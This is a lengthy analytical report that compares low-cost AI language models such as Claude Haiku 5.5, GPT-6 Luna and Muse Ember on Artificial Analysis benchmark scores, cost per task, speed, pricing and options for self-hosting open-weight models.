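| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | 32.8% | 3.3 |
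| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 15% | 20% | 3.0 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | | |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% | 34.7% | 3.5 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Declining to answer rather than guessing wrong | 5% | about 65% | 3.3 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | | |

An Elo score must be converted before it can be averaged with percentages. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, which describes the version in use in September, gives the formula as (Elo − 500) / 2000. If version 5 uses the same formula, Haiku's Elo of 1574 counts as 53.7%.

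The filled rows cover 75% of the weight and add up to about 27 points. To reach 36, Haiku must average roughly 35% on AutomationBench-AA, CritPt and HLE-Diamond. That is plausible, given that it scores 20% on research science and does well at office work.

The weights matter to a buyer because a quarter of the index is research-level science, where small models tend to do worst. That quarter is of little use to a company that wants to sort invoices.

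### Launch scores that Artificial Analysis has rerun

On AA-Briefcase, Haiku's rating is within four points of the 1578 in Anthropic's launch table. This fits the earlier inference that Anthropic took its office-work ratings from Artificial Analysis.

The scores for Haiku 5.5 agree less closely on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Artificial Analysis measured 32.8% and Anthropic reported 39.2%. The difference is about four tasks out of 66, which a different harness or chance could produce. It affects the comparison with Luna, whose launch score was 16.4%. The fair gap is 23 points if Anthropic ran both models itself, but 16 if it ran only Haiku and took Luna's score from Artificial Analysis.

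Haiku's score did not fall as steeply on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's harder version of the benchmark, as the scores of three similar models had. In Artificial Analysis's run, Haiku scores 34.9%, compared with 42% for Sonnet 5.5 and 46% for Opus 5.5. That is 76% of Opus's score, down from 85% on version 1.1, so Haiku's good result on the older version wasn't due only to smaller tasks.

### Where Luna stands

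The version 5 announcement lists Haiku but not Luna, so the best independent comparison of the two is the Coding Agent Index, where Haiku 5.5 scored 37 and Luna scored 31. Artificial Analysis ran both models at max effort, each in its own developer's tool (Claude Code for Haiku and Codex for Luna), which removes the two main doubts about Anthropic's launch table.

Indirect evidence suggests that Luna's best score on the Intelligence Index should be below Haiku's 36. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says that Muse Ember matches Haiku's best score and "beats every Luna setting". Meta is selling a competitor to both, but it took the scores from Artificial Analysis, where anyone can check them.

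How far below? The launch scores allow a rough guess:

- Haiku's 242-point lead on AA-Briefcase is worth 1.8 index points.
- A lead of 16 to 23 points on Terminal-Bench is worth 1.6 to 2.3.
- The four-point lead on FrontierCode 1.1, if it carried over to version 2.0, is worth 0.6.

These add up to between four and five points. If the two models were level on the remaining tests, Luna would score 31 or 32. They probably aren't, and those tests make up 60% of the index, so Luna could easily score a few points higher or lower.

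### Did GPT-6 Luna get worse than its predecessor?

Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's launch, reports that GPT-6 Luna scored two points below GPT-5.6 Luna on the Coding Agent Index. This has been misreported as a drop on the Intelligence Index, which would make GPT-6 Luna an unusually weak model for Anthropic to compare against. The article's Intelligence Index result is for the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, which scored 48, one point above its predecessor. The two results are easy to confuse because the article elsewhere gives both in one sentence without naming either index.

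A two-point drop in coding is small for a model at half the price. If the same difference held on the November version of the Coding Agent Index, GPT-5.6 Luna would score about 33, still four points behind Haiku.

### Version 5 and the trap of older scores

GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37 at max effort on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. Haiku 5.5 scores 36 on version 5. The two versions use different sets of tests, so the one-point difference is not evidence that Anthropic's new model is slightly worse than OpenAI's old one.

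For example, Anthropic hasn't changed Haiku 4.5, but its results on the two indexes are very different. The older figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* and the newer ones from its *Claude 4.5 Haiku*.

| Haiku 4.5 with reasoning | Earlier index | Version 5 series |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 17 | 7 |
| Cost per task | $0.21 | $0.53 |
| Time per task | 2.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

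The strongest models' scores didn't fall in the same way. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both version 4.3.2 and version 5, though its cost per task rose from $5.98 to $10.04. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore doesn't convert a score from one version to the other.

Part of the reason is that Artificial Analysis removed easy questions. The CritPt physics test started with 70 questions, and the firm dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. It also removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Weak models therefore lose points they used to earn, but strong models can still answer many of the hard questions that remain.

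Version 5 also removed three tests: GDPval-AA, the coding test SciCode and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. It added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Removing GDPval-AA probably hurt Haiku relative to Luna. In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index, 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At that weight, Haiku's 183-point lead over Luna on the test would have been worth 1.8 index points in October. But the test was also expensive for Haiku, at $0.87 per task at max effort, about twice the current average.

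Tests with private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index, the first time they have been a majority. Models are therefore less likely to score well by memorising answers, but outsiders can't check private questions for errors the way they checked Humanity's Last Exam.

### What 36 points means at other effort levels

Haiku scored 36 at max effort, but its default setting is medium. Artificial Analysis found that effort matters more on version 5 than on earlier versions. Opus 5.5 goes from 35 at low effort to 58 at max, at ten times the cost. Sonnet 5.5 gains 29 points between the same settings, compared with 20 on version 4.3.

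If Haiku lost as many points as Opus does from max to low effort, it would score about 13. It might well lose fewer, since it starts from a lower score.

Haiku at max effort scores 36 at $0.41 per task, while Opus at low effort scores 35 at $0.98. A Claude customer who needs about that level of ability therefore saves more than half by choosing the Haiku setting.

### Cost per task

For each benchmark, Artificial Analysis adds up the charges for input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers, then divides by the number of tasks. It combines the results using the same weights as the index:

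cost per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight × total cost ÷ number of tasks)

Long agent jobs account for most of this average. If an AA-Briefcase project cost $1.50 and an exam question cost one cent, with weights of 15% and 10%, Briefcase would add 22.5 cents to the cost per task and the exam would add 0.1 cents. Haiku's $0.41 is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of hard, multi-step work, but handling a support ticket will cost a tiny fraction of that.

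Haiku 4.5 costs $0.53 per task on the version 5 series. Haiku 5.5 at max effort is 23% cheaper, far less than the 75% average saving that Anthropic estimated for its customers. This comparison is slightly rough because Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 4.0 with version 4.1 between the two measurements. At that effort level, Haiku 5.5 scores 36, compared with 7 for Haiku 4.5.

### Does Haiku trail Luna on performance for the price?

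Only LeMagIT compared Haiku unfavourably with Luna, and it did so on 8 October, before version 5 came out. 量子位 wrote the same day that Haiku's cost per task had not reached the "ideal" zone. This probably refers to the corner of Artificial Analysis's chart that the firm labels "most attractive quadrant", for models with high scores and low costs.

Equal list prices don't rule this out, since Haiku may use more tokens than Luna, or its surcharge on long prompts may apply. The surcharge alone made Haiku more than three times as expensive as Luna in the 100-step agent job described in the section on prices.

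Muse Ember shows that gaps of this size occur in practice. It has the same input and output prices as Haiku and Luna and the same index score as Haiku, but it costs $0.14 per task, about a third as much as Haiku. Its cheaper cache reads, at $0.004 per million tokens instead of $0.01, can't explain the whole difference. Even if Haiku's whole bill were cache reads on short prompts, Meta's price would reduce it only to about $0.16. The rest must come from Haiku's higher token use, its long-prompt surcharge, or both.

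There is less evidence on Luna's cost. GPT-5.6 Luna cost one cent per task at low effort, which is a poor guide to the cost at max effort. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 chart is more useful because it implies that the higher-scoring of the two models, probably Haiku, also costs more.

These results make LeMagIT's judgment plausible. On long, difficult tasks, Luna probably achieves most of Haiku's score at a noticeably lower cost. There is much less reason to expect a difference on short prompts at low or medium effort, because the surcharge doesn't apply and the extra reasoning is limited.

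### When Haiku's higher score is worth the money

Dividing score by cost is a bad way to compare them, because it nearly always favours the weakest setting. Opus 5.5 gets 36 points per dollar at low effort and fewer than 6 at max, but paying for max effort is still reasonable for people who need the work done.

Cost per completed task is more informative than cost per attempt. On Terminal-Bench, Luna passes 16.4% of the tasks, while Haiku passes 32.8% according to Artificial Analysis and 39.2% according to Anthropic. To be cheaper per completed task, Luna has to cost less than half as much per attempt as Haiku by the first figure, or less than 42% as much by the second. On FrontierCode 1.1, where Luna scored 42.4% and Haiku 46.4%, Luna only has to be about 9% cheaper per attempt. At the same prices, Luna could therefore be the better buy for code changes and the worse one for long command-line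 jobs.

Fixing failures also costs money. Suppose Luna averages $0.10 per attempt, a made-up figure, and Haiku $0.41. Haiku then costs $0.31 more per attempt but is 16 percentage points more likely to finish a command-line job, so it is worth the extra money if fixing a failure costs more than about $1.90. For code changes, the threshold is $7.75 if the FrontierCode scores are treated as success rates. Either amount is only a few minutes' pay for a programmer who has to fix the failures by hand.

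Retrying with a cheaper model is a serious alternative to using a better one when good automatic tests can detect failures. At these prices, four attempts with Luna would cost about as much as one with Haiku. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the four would succeed 51% of the time, compared with 32.8% for Haiku. The real figure would be lower, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

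OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is also worth considering for anyone running Haiku at max effort. At max effort, it scores 55 for $1.27 per task, which is 19 points more than Haiku for about three times the cost. The extra 86 cents per task is often worth it for work where a failure is expensive.

### A short task from Fronset

Fronset, a company that sends each customer request to a suitable model, tests models on the short steps that make up much of Haiku's usual work. In Fronset's *Model Under the Microscope* (2026), Haiku 5.5 scores 8.56 (±0.46) on matching capabilities to categories. Opus 5.5, whose list price on short prompts is forty times Haiku's, scores 8.81 (±0.32). Haiku costs $0.0002 per call in batch mode.

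Fronset treats the two as level because their margins overlap. Two margins can overlap slightly even when the gap between the scores is statistically significant, but a direct calculation gives the same result here. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(0.46² + 0.32²), or 0.56, and the difference is only 0.25. Haiku could be anywhere from 0.3 points better than Opus to 0.8 points worse. Any difference is too small for this test to detect, which doesn't mean the two are equally good.

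Fronset scores only the calls that returned an answer, so a model that sometimes returned nothing would not lose points for it. The quoted price is for batch runs, which were not used for the quality scores. Fronset also sells a service that chooses models using these numbers, which gives it a reason to find that cheap models are often good enough. The article compares Claude models with each other and has no result for Luna.

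Even so, the result usefully qualifies Opus's 22-point lead over Haiku on the Intelligence Index. A simple classification step may not require most of Opus's extra ability.

### Measures of speed

"Fast" can refer to several different things, and Artificial Analysis measures them separately:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving anything.
- Time to first answer token also includes any reasoning that comes before the answer.
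- Output speed is the number of tokens per second once the model has started producing them.
- End-to-end response time is the total time to deliver a 500-token answer, including the wait and the reasoning, as Artificial Analysis defines it.

The table has examples from the comparison of Qwen3.5 9B (a small Alibaba model) with Haiku 4.5, and from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*.

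| Model and setting | Tokens per second | First token | First answer token | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 88 | 0.7 s | 0.7 s | 6.4 s |
| Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 96 | 23.1 s | 23.1 s | 28.3 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 58 | 1.9 s | 36.4 s | 45.1 s |
| Fable 5.1, low effort | 56 | 6.7 s | 6.7 s | 15.6 s |
| Fable 5.1, high effort | 56 | 26.2 s | 26.2 s | 35.1 s |

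The last column can be calculated from the others. For example, with reasoning, Haiku 4.5 takes 23.1 seconds to start its answer and another 5.2 seconds to write 500 tokens at 96 tokens per second.

Fable 5.1 writes at 56 tokens a second at both effort levels, but the answer takes more than twice as long at high effort because the model reasons for longer before answering. Qwen's first token arrives after two seconds, but it is part of the reasoning, and the user waits another half a minute for the answer.

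### Five minutes for a pelican

In Willison's pelican test, Haiku 5.5 also took longer at max effort mainly because it wrote more tokens. At max effort, it wrote 67,647 tokens in 309 seconds, or 219 a second. At low effort it took 7 seconds, and the cost of 0.0936 cents implies about 1,870 tokens, or roughly 270 a second. The max-effort drawing therefore took 44 times as long and used about 36 times as many tokens.

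These speeds include the wait for the first token, so the true output speed is a little higher. They also come from single runs on launch day, when traffic may have been unusual.

It is unclear whether the extra five minutes were worthwhile. Willison got a good bicycle frame at every setting above low, so medium effort was enough for that part of the drawing.

### Is Haiku faster than Luna?

Gangwar reports that Haiku 5.5 is the fastest Claude model yet. That is a comparison with Anthropic's other models and says nothing about OpenAI's.

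Willison's timings support the claim as it applies to Haiku 4.5. Artificial Analysis measured Haiku 4.5 at 108 tokens a second in late November, about half the 219 in Willison's slower run of Haiku 5.5. The new model's tokenizer splits the same text into 25% to 30% more tokens, so if both figures count each model's own tokens, Haiku 5.5 produces text about 1.6 times as fast as Haiku 4.5.

The nearest speed measurements for GPT-6 Luna are of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, and they differ. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-5.6 Luna at xhigh effort at 160 tokens a second in its comparison with Sonnet 5, but at 118 in *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3*. Speed depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so a single reading can be off by a third. If GPT-6 Luna runs at about the same speed as its predecessor, Haiku produces tokens 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. This is weak evidence, because GPT-6 Luna is a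 new model at half the price, and cheaper models are often faster.

If Haiku's output speed were 1.4 times Luna's, Haiku would still finish later on any task where it wrote more than 1.4 times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis saw a similar reversal among Claude models in June, when Sonnet 4.6 took longer per task than the larger Opus 4.8 because Sonnet used more output tokens.

Haiku 5.5 may take longer per task than Haiku 4.5, which averages 3.9 minutes on the Intelligence Index. The cost of running Haiku 5.5 at max effort implies that it uses between 1.5 and 7.7 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5, depending on how many of its prompts exceed 100,000 tokens. If output grew by the same factor and Haiku 5.5 writes twice as fast, it would take roughly 3 to 15 minutes per task. The median for models in Haiku 4.5's price class is 12.2 minutes, so that wouldn't be unusually slow, but calling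 Haiku 5.5 the "fastest Claude model" would be misleading.

Luna has a different advantage for chat and live customer support. According to Digital Matters, developers can turn off Luna's reasoning completely, which Anthropic doesn't allow for Haiku 5.5. Turning reasoning off on Haiku 4.5 cut the time to the first answer token from 22.3 seconds to 1.2 seconds. Haiku 5.5 reasons only briefly at low effort, so it may still start answering soon enough for these uses. A company that needs answers to begin within a second should time both models on its own questions, with Luna's reasoning off and Haiku at low effort. It should test through the provider it plans to use, because speeds may differ among the ten Haiku providers listed in ModelIndex.ai's *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

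## Other low-cost models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Google and others

Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November 2026, is the strongest competitor to Haiku 5.5 at the same list price. It matches Haiku's best Intelligence Index score for a third of the cost per task. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, score lower than Haiku and cost more per task. GPT-6 Luna is OpenAI's current model in this tier.

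### The small models in November 2026

The scores and costs below are for version 5 of the index as of 9 November. They come from Artificial Analysis, either directly or through the data Meta published with Muse Ember.

| Model and effort level | List price | Index score | Cost per task | Tokens per second, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, max | $0.10/$0.50 | 36 | $0.14 | no figure |
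| Haiku 5.5, max | $0.10/$0.50 (up to 100,000 tokens) | 36 | $0.41 | 219 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max | $0.15/$0.60 off-peak, $0.30/$1.20 peak | 33 | $0.60 | 230 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15/$0.50 | 28 | $0.58 | 34 to 111 |
| GPT-6 Luna, max | $0.10/$0.50 | 28 | $0.15 | no figure |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | $0.75/$3.75 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The speeds are rougher than the figures in the other columns. Haiku's comes from a single run by Willison, DeepSeek's comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*, and GLM's is a range across different hosting companies. The table omits Xiaomi's MiMo Flash and xAI's small models because the November comparison has no figures for them.

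### Does Haiku outscore the Chinese models?

Chinese press coverage of the launch claimed that Haiku 5.5 outscores DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. This is true at max effort, where Haiku leads by 3 and 8 points respectively. At its default medium effort, Haiku scores 24.6, below both models. It passes GLM at high effort (29.6) and DeepSeek at xhigh (34.3).

Haiku's lead over DeepSeek varies by test. Haiku scores 34.9% to DeepSeek's 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, and 20% to 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where the difference is about five tasks out of 70 and could be chance. The two were almost level at launch on GDPval-AA, which tests office work. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on that test, so Haiku's score of 1620 means it should win 53% of comparisons. The 20-point gap is within the usual margin of error.

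DeepSeek released an update to its model, labelled 1017, on 17 October, ten days after Haiku came out. The original had scored 40 on the Intelligence Index in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026), and the update scored 45 on version 4.3.2 in October. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis put the update at 32 on version 5, tied with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for first among models with available weights. If the update also added five points on version 5, the original would have scored about 28 there, so the update probably cut Haiku's lead by more than half.

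DeepSeek's lightweight model, V4.1-Flash, was 13 points behind Opus 5.5 on the older index and 26 points behind on version 5, which has harder science and coding tests. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* describes the update as bringing the model closer to the frontier, which was a fair reading of the older index.

GLM-5.3-Flash's results differ even more on the new index. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists a score of 57 and a cost of $0.09 per task on version 4.1.1, which was in use in August. The model now scores 28 and costs $0.58 per task.

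### DeepSeek's peak and off-peak prices

Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek doubles every rate at peak times.

| Dollars per million tokens | Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 | Haiku 5.5, over 100,000 | DeepSeek, off-peak | DeepSeek, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
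| Cache read | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.003 | $0.006 |

The second Chinese claim is that Haiku is cheaper than DeepSeek's off-peak price for everything except cache reads. 量子位 put the comparison in its headline as a pun on the name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It replaced "feng", which sounds like the Chinese word for "peak", with "valley", the word used for off-peak.

The claim is true only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, where Haiku costs a third less than off-peak DeepSeek for input and a sixth less for output. On longer prompts, Haiku costs more than three times as much for input and more than four times as much for output. The comparison assumes that both models' tokenizers produce the same number of tokens from the same text. If Haiku's tokenizer produced 20% more, its output would cost the same as DeepSeek's on the shorter prompts.

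The exception for cache reads greatly affects the cost of running agents. The 100-step agent from the section on prices costs $0.55 on Haiku. DeepSeek would charge about $0.09 off-peak or $0.18 at peak, billing new text at its ordinary cache-miss rates. Even in the first 50 steps, before Haiku's long-prompt surcharge applies, the agent costs $0.04 on DeepSeek off-peak and $0.05 on Haiku. DeepSeek becomes cheaper than Haiku once the cached history passes about 14,000 tokens.

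For work that involves little rereading, such as sorting a month of support tickets overnight, Haiku has a bigger advantage than the claim suggests. A customer who can wait for DeepSeek's off-peak hours can probably also wait for Anthropic's batch service, where Haiku costs $0.05/$0.25.

Cost per task is a better measure for harder jobs. DeepSeek's $0.60 per task is probably a peak-price figure, because Artificial Analysis used the peak rates in October. The same work would cost $0.30 off-peak. Haiku at xhigh effort costs $0.25 and scores one point higher than DeepSeek, so it is still slightly ahead, but the margin is small enough that a buyer with long agent jobs should test both.

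### Haiku, Luna and Muse Ember at equal cost

Meta's data include several effort levels for Haiku 5.5, Luna and Muse Ember. The table gives the index score and the cost per task.

| Model | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | no figure | no figure | 33.9, $0.116 | 35.8, $0.136 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 24.6, $0.092 | 29.6, $0.159 | 34.3, $0.248 | 36.2, $0.411 |
| GPT-6 Luna | no figure | 21.4, $0.073 | 23.3, $0.104 | 27.8, $0.152 |

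By these figures, Haiku does not trail Luna on performance for the price, at least for the kind of work in the index. LeMagIT's complaint looked plausible because Luna costs much less than Haiku when both run at max effort. But Haiku at high effort scores 1.8 points higher than Luna at max and costs less than a cent more. Haiku at medium costs less and scores higher than Luna at xhigh. Luna keeps an advantage only at the lowest price, where its high setting costs 7 cents and Haiku has no published figure to compare.

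Luna's 27.8 is also lower than the 31 or 32 expected from its launch results. One reason is that it trails Haiku by almost ten points on FrontierCode 2.0 (25.2% against 34.9%), compared with only four on version 1.1.

LeMagIT made the same complaint about Haiku's Chinese competitors. On the November figures, that complaint is also wrong, more clearly for GLM than for DeepSeek. Haiku at high effort beats GLM-5.3-Flash by more than a point at about a quarter of the cost.

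At xhigh effort, Muse Ember nearly matches Haiku at xhigh for less than half the cost. Its cheaper cache reads help a lot, because cached input makes up most of the cost in Artificial Analysis's agent tests. It also uses about a third as many output tokens as Haiku at max effort.

Going from xhigh to max raises Haiku's cost by two-thirds but its score by less than two points, so xhigh is the highest sensible setting for most buyers.

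### Where Muse Ember is weaker

Muse Ember and Haiku have the same total score but different strengths. Muse Ember is better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (40.9% against 32.8%) but worse on FrontierCode 2.0 (27.2% against 34.9%) and AA-Briefcase (1521 against 1574). In its own coding tool, Muse Code, it scores 46 on the Coding Agent Index, nine points above Haiku in Claude Code. Much of that lead comes from a test of answering questions about code, so a team that wants code changes a maintainer would accept may still prefer Haiku.

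Muse Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience it answers 21.1% of questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for Haiku and 50.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Artificial Analysis reports that it "rarely hallucinates", with a hallucination rate half of Haiku's. This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't get right.

Muse Ember gets the lower rate mainly by declining more often. Out of 100 questions, it answers about 21 correctly and 14 or 15 wrongly, and declines the rest. Haiku answers about 35 correctly and 23 wrongly. When either model answers, it is right about 60% of the time, so Muse Ember's answers are no more trustworthy than Haiku's. Muse Ember suits a system that can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

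### What Meta's tests add about Haiku and Luna

Meta's launch table also has results missing from Anthropic's. On OSWorld 2.1, Haiku has a partial score of 68.9% and finishes 27.8% of the tasks, while Luna has a partial score of 50.5% and finishes 17.0%. Anthropic's 72.4% for Haiku was therefore a partial score. Luna's partial score is slightly higher than the 48.9% Anthropic reported, so Anthropic's testing doesn't seem to have put Luna at much of a disadvantage. Haiku leads in both tables, by about 18 points in Meta's and 23.5 in Anthropic's.

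Luna beats Haiku on four benchmarks in the same table. Its largest leads are on AutomationBench-AA, which tests jobs in business software (20.2 against 13.9), and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long documents (22.8 against 20.8). Both are part of the Intelligence Index, and neither appears in the figures reported from Anthropic's launch table. Luna is also slightly ahead on Meta's internal index of personal and knowledge work (37.0 against 36.1) and barely ahead on Agents' Last Exam, which tests end-to-end agent tasks (57.1 against 57.0). Meta's AutomationBench numbers need some care because Meta's table lists Muse Ember at 37.8, while Artificial Analysis reports 68.1% for the same model. The two evidently count success differently.

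Meta, like Anthropic, chose its tests to sell its own model. But Meta had little reason to favour Luna over Haiku, so its table is useful for comparing those two.

### Google, xAI and the situation in December

OpenAI hasn't replaced Luna. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists only Astra and Sol in the mid-November GPT-6.2 release, and OpenAI's later price list still includes GPT-6 Luna. However, GPT-6.2 Sol affects the decision to run Haiku at max effort. It scores 57 at roughly $0.94 per task, about 15% of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, and improves on GPT-6.1 Sol in both score and cost.

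Google has released nothing comparable at Haiku's price since October. *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists its November models as Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen. Hydrogen, released on 12 November, succeeds the Flash line, but its list price of $1.50/$7.50 is fifteen times Haiku's. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives Hydrogen's index score as 54, so it competes with much larger models.

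The older Gemini 3.8 Flash costs half as much as Hydrogen until 31 December 2026. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, its price then rises to match Hydrogen's $1.50/$7.50. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points behind Argon's 53 on version 4.3 of the index, which puts it at 41. DeepSeek's October update scored 45 on a slightly later version, and even its peak price is less than half the list price.

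The latest model in Google's cheaper Flash-Lite line seems to be Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). It has no version 5 score to compare with Haiku's.

The evidence on Xiaomi and xAI is only indirect. In mid-November, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on Artificial Analysis's Pareto frontier for score and cost per task. If the firm had tested MiMo Flash or a small Grok model by then, some other model scored at least as high and cost no more per task. The same applies to the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Google, at the prices Artificial Analysis used.

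### What open weights offer

DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under the MIT licence. The licence allows commercial use, so any company can run the models or sell access to them. Anthropic, by contrast, decides who may host Haiku, and the main hosts all charge Anthropic's price.

A buyer of GLM-5.3-Flash can choose from far more hosts. ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 on 12 October. Relace charges $0.04 per million input tokens, about a quarter of Z.ai's own price, but produces only 34 tokens a second. Sail Research charges $0.045 and produces 111.

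The provider with the lowest input price isn't always the cheapest to use. Sail Research's headline input price is much lower than Z.ai's, but it charges $0.029 for cached input, while Z.ai's 83% discount reduces its cached price to about $0.026. The 100-step agent would cost about $0.33 on Sail Research's service and $0.31 on Z.ai's. It would cost $0.16 on Relace, which charges $0.013 for cached input.

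Hosts can also differ in quality. Sail Research runs GLM in a compressed form called fp4, which stores each weight in four bits. Compression saves memory and can make a model faster, but may reduce its accuracy. Willison (2026) has a post from the previous year on tests by Artificial Analysis in which one open model performed inconsistently across hosts. Artificial Analysis now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure such differences, and added GLM-5.3-Flash in November. A buyer should check a host's results there, because the model's index score of 28 may not hold on a cheap host.

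### Running a model on one's own hardware

Some buyers have good reasons to run a model themselves. Confidential text stays on their machines, they can train the model further on their own data, and nobody can withdraw or change the version they depend on.

Memory is the main obstacle to running these models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 16 billion for each token. *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists 320 billion parameters for GLM, with 18 billion used for each token. This mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation for each token, but the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory.

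An earlier DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters was a 167 GB download. At the same compression, V4.1 Flash would take about 300 GB. Four Nvidia H100 processors have 320 GB of memory in total, which would leave very little room for long prompts. Eight would be more realistic.

Suppose a server with eight such processors rents for $16 an hour. The same $16 buys about 27 million output tokens from DeepSeek at off-peak prices. To match that, the server would have to produce around 7,400 tokens a second, equal to 32 simultaneous answers at the speed of DeepSeek's own service. The target is lower once DeepSeek's charges for input are counted, but a company whose server sits idle at night will rarely save money by running the model itself.

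A desktop machine is cheaper and much slower. One developer ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each, at about 15 tokens a second. At that speed, generating the 67,647 tokens Haiku used for its max-effort pelican would take 75 minutes instead of five.

Smaller open models avoid most of these costs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B needs about 14 GB for its weights at four bits each, so it can run on a good gaming graphics card. In August it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on that generation of the index, so Qwen's score on version 5 could well be much lower. It may still be good enough for sorting documents that have to stay on site.
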